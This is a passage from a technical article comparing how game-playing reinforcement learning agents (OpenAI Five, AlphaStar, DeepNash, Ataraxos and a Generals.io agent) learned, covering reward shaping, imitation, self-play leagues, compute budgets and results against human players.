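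Researchers have since made stale data less harmful when training language models with rewards. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, loses accuracy when data is 16 versions old and collapses at 32, while a corrected form of it remains stable. On one eight-billion-parameter model, the corrected form scored 53.7% with data 16 versions old, against 53.8% for ordinary training on fresh data. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that in Llama models the limit depends on staleness multiplied by the learning rate, so smaller updates make it possible to train on older data. These numbers don't carry over directly to an agent that starts from nothing, because the language models were already pretrained and each version of OpenAI Five covered 32 updates. Using older data also mainly saves waiting time, since the agent still has to produce the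 data once.

### Looking 6 to 12 minutes ahead

The optimisers saw only 34 seconds of play at a time, but the agent could learn a strategy that takes ten minutes because it had a value function. At the end of each 34-second piece, this function's prediction of future reward stood in for the rest of the game. Once the agent has learned that a certain position at minute 20 is good, actions at minute 19 that lead to it get credit. The agent then values the positions at minute 19 more highly too, and over many games credit reaches earlier and earlier actions.

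A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, determines how far back it goes. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, and the horizon is

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. OpenAI Five's final setting was γ = 1 − 1/6300, which gives 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.

To test whether such long horizons help, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the starting agent kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though each extension added less than the one before. They conclude that the algorithm can assign credit correctly over many minutes. However, the test started from an agent that already played well, and its reward included many intermediate results, so it does not show that an untrained agent could learn a 12-minute plan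 from a single reward at the end. Rerun began with a three-minute horizon and never went beyond six minutes, yet it overtook the original agent.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained small networks to predict coming events from the contents of the agent's memory, such as which enemy building a hero would help to destroy, and found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, these networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second, they stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Events could be predicted earlier with agents from later in training.

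Such a prediction shows that the memory contains information about what will happen, but not that the agent represents a goal and acts to reach it. A network could contain signs of an attack simply because the situation usually leads to one. The agent still carried out coordinated attacks over a minute or more against champions who were trying to stop it, although nobody had built subgoals into the system.

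### How much of the skill came from reward alone?

OpenAI Five got far more guidance from its rewards than the hide-and-seek agents did. Its developers rewarded it for winning and also for many things that human players consider useful. The table lists some of these rewards, with those for gold and experience given per 1,000 points.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
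| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | +6 | The hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | +2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

The developers then subtracted the other team's average reward from these amounts, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. They also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% every ten minutes, so destroying a barracks after 30 minutes earned 1.3 instead of 6.

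Another adjustment, called team spirit, set how much of each hero's reward went into a common pool. At 0 each hero kept its own rewards, and at 1 all five shared equally. Low values worked best at first, because a hero learned faster from the results of its own actions. The original run raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 during training, so that the heroes ended up working for the team.

The agent was trained to maximise these points, not its chance of winning, so training could miss improvements. While debugging, a team member found that setting a group of 128 parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Training had missed this change, probably because it hardly affected the shaped reward.

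The developers also made rare successes more common. Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward, easily killed untrained agents, and they learned to avoid it permanently. The developers therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill and the agents could discover that the fight was worthwhile.

Throughout the project, scripts chose which items to buy and which abilities to improve, controlled the courier that delivers items, and decided which items a hero kept ready for use. OpenAI used no recordings of human games to train the policy, but it used statistics on human purchases when it varied the items in training. The agent received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of the images on a player's screen. Berner and colleagues estimate that rendering those images would have required many times more compute.

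OpenAI Five played a smaller version of the game than professionals do, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. In a short test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, which suggests that the restriction saved little training time. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players on the new heroes and did not improve fast enough to reach professional level before the match. The longer attempt is better evidence of how much training expert play requires, since the short test covered only the early stages of training.

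In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all the shaped rewards and rewarded the agent only for winning or losing, with a horizon of an hour. The agent still learned to beat the scripted bot consistently and reached a TrueSkill of 155. Self-play makes this possible because it keeps the chance of winning near one half. But the agent needed far more games than one with shaped rewards to reach the same skill. It played the opening poorly and did better in the fights near the end, where actions are closest to the only reward.

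OpenAI had seen something similar in an earlier version of the project, in which one hero plays against another. When rewarded only for winning, the agent trained about ten times slower, partly stalled midway, and reached the level of semi-professionals but not that of OpenAI's best bot. The same slowdown in the full game would turn 45,000 simulated years into 450,000. That figure is only an illustration, because neither experiment continued to the level of the world champions, and the slowdown may well grow as the remaining improvements become harder to detect in a single win or loss.

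## AlphaStar: human games first, then reward

OpenAI Five's developers guided it with shaped rewards. DeepMind helped AlphaStar differently, by training it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games of StarCraft II before it learned from winning and losing. By October 2019, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of the game's ranked players.

### Why trial and error gets stuck in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg). Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources for buildings, armies and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. As in Dota 2, players see enemy units only near their own.

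*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) puts the number of possible actions at about 10²⁶ per step, whereas OpenAI Five chose among at most 80,000. Each action specifies one of several hundred types, the units that carry it out, a target on a 256 × 256 grid, and how long the agent waits before it looks at the game again. The number somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many actions have almost the same effect and the network chooses the type, units and target one after another.

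Exploration is a bigger problem than the length of the game. A game takes about ten minutes and AlphaStar acted every 0.37 seconds on average, so it made about 1,600 decisions per game, compared with 20,000 for OpenAI Five. Exploration is hard because many strategies, like box surfing in hide-and-seek, work only when the agent can carry out all of their parts. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it must construct the right buildings in the right order, spend resources on the aircraft and learn to fly them, which takes thousands of game steps. An agent that does only part of this loses more often than before, so the policy gradient pushes it back towards ground units.

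If a strategy needs 20 particular decisions and the agent makes each one time in ten, it completes the strategy by chance once in 10²⁰ games. Self-play doesn't solve this, because two copies that have learned to use only ground units can play evenly matched games forever without either trying aircraft properly.

Early experiments supported this. In *StarCraft II*, Calderone, Keet and colleagues (2017) released the software that lets agents play the game and used it to test standard reinforcement learning agents. The agents reached novice level in small exercises but made no significant progress in the full game.

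### Imitation first

DeepMind first trained one network for each race on the 971,000 games, which came from the top 22% of players. At each step the network received what the player could observe and predicted the player's action, and training raised the probability it gave to the action the player took. DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

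The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. A network trained this way can play many strategies, depending on the z it receives.

### Then reward, with two ties to human play

DeepMind then trained AlphaStar by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaStar received no reward for gathering resources or destroying enemy units, and DeepMind used no discount factor, so the result counted in full however far away it was. But human games still influenced the training in two ways.

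One was a penalty whenever the agent's action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. Suppose people build aircraft in 10% of games, and the agent keeps losing when it builds them. With reward alone, it would soon stop. The penalty discourages it from abandoning aircraft, so it keeps trying them and has a chance to learn to use them well.

The other was a reward for following a human strategy. In some games the main agents received a z drawn at random from the human data and earned extra reward for staying close to it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another, measured how close their order of construction was. Each type of extra reward was active with 25% probability.

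AlphaStar also reused its data, though reuse had brought OpenAI Five little benefit. It learned from each step twice and used several methods to handle data from older versions of itself. One, V-trace, gives less weight to old actions that the current policy would be unlikely to take. Another, UPGO, moves the policy towards stretches of play that went better than the value function predicted. In a test against fixed opponents, an agent with V-trace alone won 49% of its games. A better way of training the value function raised this to 73%, and UPGO raised it to 82%.

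Like the critic in hide-and-seek, AlphaStar's value function received hidden information during training, in this case the opponent's observations. Without them, the win rate in the same test fell from 82% to 22%.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. If the agent trains only against itself, the second version learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so training appears to be working, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

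Fictitious self-play avoids this by training the agent against all its past versions. No move does better than any other against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so the agent gains nothing by switching moves.

StarCraft II has many such circles, because every type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million among the players they trained. In each circle, player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games.

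Fictitious self-play has a cost of its own, since the agent spends many games on opponents that it already beats almost every time. DeepMind therefore chose opponents by how often the agent beat them. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the chance of playing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Some agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength. The table shows how the two rules would divide an agent's games among three invented opponents, with p = 2.

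| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of games under (1 − x)² | Share of games under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 28% | 55% |
| 20% | 72% | 35% |

The second rule suits an agent that would otherwise lose nearly every game, because a result teaches most when the odds are even.

### The league

DeepMind trained 12 agents at once, in what it called a league. They had three different roles:

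- Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. They played about a third of their games against the current main agents and half against past players under the first rule. The rest were mainly against opponents that they had forgotten how to beat.
- Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
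- Six league exploiters trained to find strategies that beat the whole league. The system saved copies of them in a similar way and reset them a quarter of the time.

The saved copies stayed in the league as opponents but no longer learned, and by the end there were almost 900. Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to a friend who practises with a player to expose that player's flaws.

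In short tests, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. (Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a larger gap between two players means a more predictable result.) Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 of main agents that also played past versions. But it won an average of only 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the agents that mixed self-play with games against past versions. Circling, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, therefore lowered AlphaStar's average strength only slightly in these tests, but it left the agent with weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

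### The budget: 200 years or 1,100?

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and played 16,000 games at once.

A widely repeated figure for AlphaStar's experience is "up to 200 years" of play per agent. DeepMind published it in January 2019 for an earlier version that played only Protoss, trained for 14 days and used 16 TPUs per agent. The paper on the final version contains enough information for a separate estimate:

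50,000 steps a second × 44 days ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps

1.9 × 10¹¹ steps ÷ 2 uses of each step ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁰ new steps

9.5 × 10¹⁰ new steps × 0.37 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,100 years

This is an estimate, not a figure from DeepMind. It assumes that training ran without interruption, that the agent acted as often in training as in its games against people, and that the 50,000 steps include the repeats. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) also interprets the 50,000 as including them. If the steps excluded the repeats, the estimate would be 2,200 years.

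Two checks support the lower number. At human speed, 16,000 simultaneous games would produce about 1,900 years of play in 44 days, so 1,100 years means the games ran at a little over half human speed, much like OpenAI Five's. At the same rate, 14 days with half as many TPUs would give about 180 years, which fits DeepMind's January figure. The figures therefore differ mainly because the final version trained for three times as long on twice the hardware. However, Vinyals estimated roughly 200 years in a Rock Paper Shotgun interview about the final version, *I spoke to Google about their AI*. He may have been repeating the older number.

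If each agent played the estimated 1,100 years, the whole league played about 13,000 years, compared with OpenAI Five's 45,000. At ten minutes each, the 971,000 human games come to about 18 years of play, less than 2% of what each agent then played.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* puts the price of repeating the training at about $3.2 million, from the cloud rate of $8 an hour for each TPU:

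1,056 hours × 12 agents × 32 TPUs × $8 = $3,244,032

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves tuning and evaluation out of its cost estimate, which also omits the roughly 50,000 processor cores that ran the games. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per step gives about 22 petaflop/s-days for the whole league's learning, but the true figure is probably many times higher because the network applies some of its weights separately to each of up to 512 units.

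### Results against human players

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed that they might face it. To make the games fairer, DeepMind required AlphaStar to move a camera around the map as people do and limited it to 22 actions in five seconds. AlphaStar still received lists of units and their properties instead of an image.

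| Stage | Average standing among ranked players |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | Above 84% |
| After 27 days of league training | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | Top 0.15% |

The final version reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, winning 61 of 90 games. This is a small sample compared with OpenAI Five's 7,257 public games. Opponents also didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not study it and prepare a strategy against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well the agent would hold up under repeated play.

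Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), examined the published recordings and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with unusual strategies, such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun towers. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing, so it was slow to respond.

### What the human games contributed

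Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with less human data or none. The table lists their ratings and, for comparison, those of three simple bots.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reward only, no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
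| The same, with human strategies (z) as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent remained far below the weakest bot that plays at all. Training the imitation network on reward added only 84 points without a penalty for departing from human play, and adding that penalty raised the score by another 380. In this test, human games were therefore more useful as a guide to which strategies were worth practising throughout training than as a starting point.

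The experiment shows that learning without human data was far slower, but it doesn't establish DeepMind's conclusion that an agent would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game without some prior knowledge. It covered one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, about 5% of a main agent's total in the full run. Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, went through that many steps in about seven hours of its two months of training. The experiment leaves open whether a hundred or a thousand times more experience would have been enough. In Dota 2 a larger scale had been enough, though shaped rewards helped.

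AlphaStar is therefore evidence of what reward can add to imitation, but little evidence of what reward can do alone. Imitating about 18 years of human play brought the agent above 84% of players, and roughly 1,100 years of practice per agent then raised it to the top 0.15%. Pretraining on text also starts with imitation, on a larger scale. Both methods need existing human records of the skill, and Vinyals and colleagues note that theirs works only where many demonstrations exist.

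Agents can also learn more from human games than AlphaStar's imitation stage did. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes agents that learned only from recorded human games, some through reinforcement learning on the recordings. The best won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's published imitation agent.

### Later agents: cheaper, narrower and still built on human games

Several teams have since trained strong StarCraft II agents with less computation, all using human play. At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, Han and colleagues built TStarBot-X and Huang and colleagues built ROA-Star, and both teams published detailed training figures. The number of steps for TStarBot-X is calculated from its reported training speed.

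| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races played | 3 | 1 (Zerg) | 1 (Protoss) |
| Maps in the tests against people | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Human games | 971,000 | 309,571 | 120,938 |
| Chips for the whole league | 384 TPUs | 144 V100 GPUs | 256 V100 GPUs |
| Training time | 44 days | 57 days | 50 days |
| Steps per main agent, with repeats | 190 billion | 33 billion | 44 billion |
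| Results against people | Top 0.15% on Battle.net | 11–1 against two Grandmasters | 35–30 against four professionals |

Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's method, but their league produced new experience at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the league explored little else. The researchers suspected too little exploration, so they added more human knowledge. They trained separate imitation networks on recordings of six units or strategies and started exploiters from these networks. They also wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which unit counters which, because an agent would need an enormous number of games to learn what a person can read in the instructions.

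TStarBot-X also trained on each step about five times on average, far more than had worked in Dota 2. The two cases are not closely comparable, because TStarBot-X began with a competent policy and corrected for old data.

Huang and colleagues instead made the exploiters more systematic. Some practised the main agent's best strategies, and others practised the human strategies it played worst. They also trained their agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting. In a ten-day comparison on equal hardware, the main agent of their system, ROA-Star, won at least 44% of its games against every player from either league. The main agent of a rebuilt AlphaStar won 1% of its games against its hardest opponent.

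The claim that ROA-Star needed "orders of magnitude" fewer resources than AlphaStar overstates the difference. Its main agent processed about a quarter as many steps as AlphaStar's, and it had to learn only one match-up. But its test against people was more demanding than AlphaStar's, because three of the professionals played 20 games each and could study recordings during breaks. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished level with two of them.

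*SCC* (2021) reports victories over top professionals in a live event with about a tenth of the computation, but Huang and colleagues point out that this agent acted much faster than people can. The Chinese company SenseTime says its agent DI-star matched professionals after five weeks of training. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a software directory, lists trained models only for Zerg against Zerg.

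Agents trained on much smaller budgets have so far played mainly against the game's own bots. Liu, Pang and colleagues, in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, cut the number of possible actions about tenfold by extracting common action sequences from expert games and letting the agent choose among them. In *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a single network learned by imitation and then improved through reward over several days of training. One version practised only against the "easy" Zerg bot but developed a strategy that also worked moderately well against the "hard" one.

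## Stratego and Generals.io: superhuman play on a small budget

AlphaStar and the StarCraft II agents that followed it all learned from human games. Two recent agents for simpler games beat the best human players without learning from human games, each after about a week of training on at most 16 graphics chips. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, whose training for the board game Stratego cost less than $8,000. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

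### Why bluffing makes self-play hard

Stratego is like chess with hidden pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board, and the players then take turns moving. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal theirs and the weaker one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. The hidden pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em poker player has only 1,326 possible hands.

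In Stratego, a player may bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were a strong one, but each bluff is worth less the more often the player bluffs, as Zewe explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). A strong chess move, by contrast, stays strong however often a player makes it. A Stratego agent therefore has to learn how often to make each move, as well as which moves are good.

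The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time. Plain self-play tends to circle the equilibrium without reaching it, which is one reason DeepMind built a league of opponents for AlphaStar.

### DeepNash: expert play for millions of dollars

DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, DeepNash, also started from random weights and used no human games. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stopped the circling by changing the reward. Whenever the agent makes a move a, it loses

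η log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

and its opponent gains the same amount. Here π is the agent's policy, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If η is 0.2 and the agent makes a move 40% of the time where the reference makes it 10% of the time, the move costs 0.28 points, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

With this penalty, learning settles on a single compromise between winning and staying close to the reference strategy. The algorithm then uses that compromise as the new reference and repeats the process. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The first reference strategy is to show heads 99.9% of the time. After one round of learning, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%, and later rounds bring both to the equilibrium. In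 small games, this process provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash used a neural network to approximate the same steps in Stratego.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and took third place, which DeepMind (2022) described as an all-time top-three ranking among human experts. Sokota and colleagues consider this weaker evidence than it sounds, because most strong players had left Gravon by then and its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. Opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

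| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for a week, plus 4 for 4 days |
| Games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues put Ataraxos at roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost, 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples. DeepNash's cost is an estimate based on one developer's memory of how long the training took, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

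These fractions differ because they measure separate savings. Ataraxos used fewer samples, playing a thirtieth of the games, so it learned much more from each one. It also trained on at most a quarter of its moves, choosing the most informative, so the number of training examples fell further than the number of games. The cost fell about 500-fold while the number of games fell about 34-fold, so each game also became about 15 times cheaper, probably because of newer chips and a faster simulator.

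### How Ataraxos learned from fewer games

Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Both start from random weights and learn from the results of self-play games, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training took 208 billion steps, each a move by either player.

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos is trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, but its reference for moves never changes. That reference picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Early in training, the penalty is strong and each update can change the policy a lot. Under the published schedules, the penalty on moves falls about 24-fold over the whole run, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, falls 20-fold.

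The penalty stops the agent from becoming predictable too soon. When Sokota and colleagues reduced it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but then stopped varying its moves, could learn little more, and often became easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the agent stayed weak because it was still playing partly at random.

Apart from these schedules, the method is close to the ordinary policy gradient. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat the policy gradient in games with hidden information. Ataraxos is strong evidence against that assumption, and the same techniques set records in the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu. Each network that played Hanabi trained for two days on a single chip.

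### The record against top players, and what search adds

Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Niemeijer had three weeks for the games, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

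Some of this strength comes from search during play. Before each move, Ataraxos uses a third network, the belief network, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. This network learned from the final agent's own games, where the identities of those pieces are known. Ataraxos then plays out 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, spread over its legal moves, and averages the predicted results for each legal move. Finally, it updates its policy once more, for this decision only, and picks a move from the updated probabilities.

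The table shows how much search contributed in tests between programs. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, and Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego because random play can shrink the margins.

| Version | Chip time per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 seconds | 2,095 |
| Search with random-play beliefs about hidden pieces | 1.07 seconds | 2,148 |
| Search with the belief network | 1.26 seconds | 2,218 |
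| The same, without a penalty for departing from the network's policy | 1.26 seconds | 1,733 |

Search added 123 points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the network alone, and used about 300 times as much computation per move. Search can also weaken play, as the last row shows. Its continuations have the opponent play like the network, so without the penalty it exploits habits that other opponents don't have.

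Niemeijer never played a formal series of full Stratego against the network without search, but he did play one of Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side. The network beat him 26–21 with 3 draws, and it also beat two other world champions, 29–17 and 36–12. With search, it beat Niemeijer 31–14 with 5 draws in a second series, although by then he had seen 50 of its games. In Barrage, at least, training alone was enough to beat the best players, and search widened the margin against Niemeijer.

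### Generals.io: one reward at the end of the game

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft II. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, and each tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Bases and captured castles produce soldiers, and ordinary land produces them more slowly. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and soldiers. Both players move at the same time, every half second. They can bluff by attacking on one side while an army goes round the other side unseen.

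The team's previous agent needed several of the aids that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had used. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained it to imitate 16,320 human games, then added shaped rewards and a pool of past opponents. After 36 hours on one H100, it ranked among the top 25 players.

Straka and colleagues built the 2026 agent without human games, pretraining, shaped rewards or scripted decisions. The agent played only against its current self and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They did help it by adding a hand-built memory, which included where it had last seen enemy soldiers and how long ago. Ataraxos had similar help from inputs that record which pieces have threatened, avoided or protected others.

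The agent's network had 15 million parameters, a tenth as many as OpenAI Five's, and trained for seven days on four H200 chips. Straka and colleagues don't give the total experience, but it follows from their settings. Each chip produced 262,144 frames (turns of a game) in every round of training, and the version they tested had gone through 38,000 rounds:

262,144 frames × 4 chips × 38,000 rounds ≈ 40 billion frames

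At half a second per turn, the run's 40 billion frames are about 630 simulated years. The trained agent's games against itself average about 730 turns, so the run would be roughly 55 million games. The reward contains at most one bit per game, so it provided at most about 7 megabytes of information over the whole run.

Straka and colleagues entered this version in the game's public ranking for two months from April 2026, without training it further. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 69.6% of its games against people in the highest rating band. By September it had also won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. It beat the other top-rated human 32–18 and the team's 2025 agent 22–1, losing once to the agent because of a failed connection.

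The long record against Mithraaaa suggests that the agent has no weakness that a top player can easily exploit, which AlphaStar's 90 games could not show. The agent used no search and took about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop without a graphics chip. It can therefore act on every half-second turn without tiring, which may give it some advantage over people, although they can queue moves in advance.

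### Starting with the two bases close together

An agent that starts with random weights learns almost nothing on a full-size map. Its soldiers wander, and *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* explains that it almost never captures the enemy general. Self-play helps only if somebody wins. In this training setup, a game without a winner ends after 2,048 turns with a reward of 0 for both sides, so if nearly every game ends that way, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

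An army moving at random is less likely to reach the enemy base when the bases are farther apart. If it moved in one of four random directions each turn, it would follow a given path of two squares once in 16 attempts and a given path of 17 squares once in 17 billion. The real odds are better, because many paths lead to the base and each game allows many attempts, but they still fall steeply with distance. The army also has to be large enough to win when it arrives, and it leaves at least one soldier behind on every square.

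Straka and colleagues therefore started with the bases 2 to 6 squares apart, where random play sometimes ends in a capture. They then widened the distance in four more stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 squares, the range in real games. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that made random moves.

This curriculum makes success more likely without rewarding any particular style of play. It is still a form of human help, because the designers had to know which change would make the game easier. They also needed a simulator in which they could move the bases.

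### A simulator on the graphics chip

The team's 2025 simulator ran on ordinary processors, as OpenAI Five's games did. Straka and colleagues rewrote the rules as operations on large arrays of numbers, so that a graphics chip can update hundreds of thousands of boards at once without moving the data off the chip.

On the same 64-thread machine, the new program ran 684,000 frames a second, compared with 8,800 for the old one. On a single H200 GPU, the new program ran 42.8 million. To check its rules, the team replayed 10,000 ranked human games, and every square matched the official game after every turn.

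Simulating 40 billion frames would take 52 days at 8,800 frames a second and 16 minutes at 42.8 million. But the benchmark used random moves and no neural network, and in the training run each chip averaged only about 16,500 frames a second. Nearly all the time therefore went into running and training the network, so a faster simulator would have saved little time.

Ataraxos also runs its simulator on the graphics chip. To save memory, it reconstructs the network's large earlier observations from the history of moves when they are needed for training, instead of storing them.

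Like Madrona, the engine built for faster hide-and-seek, these simulators save time but not samples.

### Training on a quarter of the steps

Once simulation took almost no compute, the next step was to reduce the compute used to train the network. In many positions the outcome is almost certain. A player who has lost most of their army will usually lose whatever they do next, so every action has an advantage close to zero. Training on these steps takes as long as training on any others but improves the policy very little.

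After each round of play, Straka and colleagues ranked all the steps by the size of their advantage, whether positive or negative, and trained on only the top quarter. They tested this filter with five runs per setting, and each run lasted 24 hours on one chip. The last column compares the runs after about 4,400 rounds, when they had all used about the same number of frames.

| Share of steps kept | Rounds in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo after equal frames |
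|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,557 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,855 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,827 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,748 |

Given equal time, the filtered runs finished 150 to 250 points ahead of the unfiltered ones. Keeping a quarter of the steps cut a round from about 20 seconds to 9 rather than 5, because playing the games took as long as before. The filtered runs used the saved time to play more games.

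Given the same number of frames, the filter had no clear advantage. Two of the five runs that kept 25% were still stuck at an early stage after 4,400 rounds, while the other three were about 200 points ahead of the unfiltered runs. Straka and colleagues conclude that all the settings learn about equally fast per frame, so in Generals.io the filter saves time but not samples.

In Stratego, a similar filter made each round about 2.5 times as fast. The agent also needed fewer steps to reach a given strength and ended up stronger. Sokota and colleagues say this needs further investigation. One possible explanation is that the discarded steps contain mostly noise, which would matter more in a game where both sides play partly at random.

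### Averaging the weights

Each round of training changes the network, and some changes make it worse against opponents that it no longer meets. Both teams therefore kept a second set of weights, a running average of the first:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights

Training continues with the current weights, and only the finished agent uses the averaged weights, which cover roughly the last thousand rounds. In Generals.io, the averaged weights were weaker than the current ones for the first few thousand rounds because the average included the nearly random early weights. From round 4,000 onwards they were stronger at every test in all three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points. By round 39,000 their lead had shrunk to 32 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of games against the current weights.

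The average makes the agent slightly stronger with almost no extra compute and no extra games. Straka and colleagues suggest that it may preserve the agent's ability to beat older strategies. If so, it has a small part of the effect that AlphaStar's saved opponents had, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Shaped rewards gave a head start that shrank

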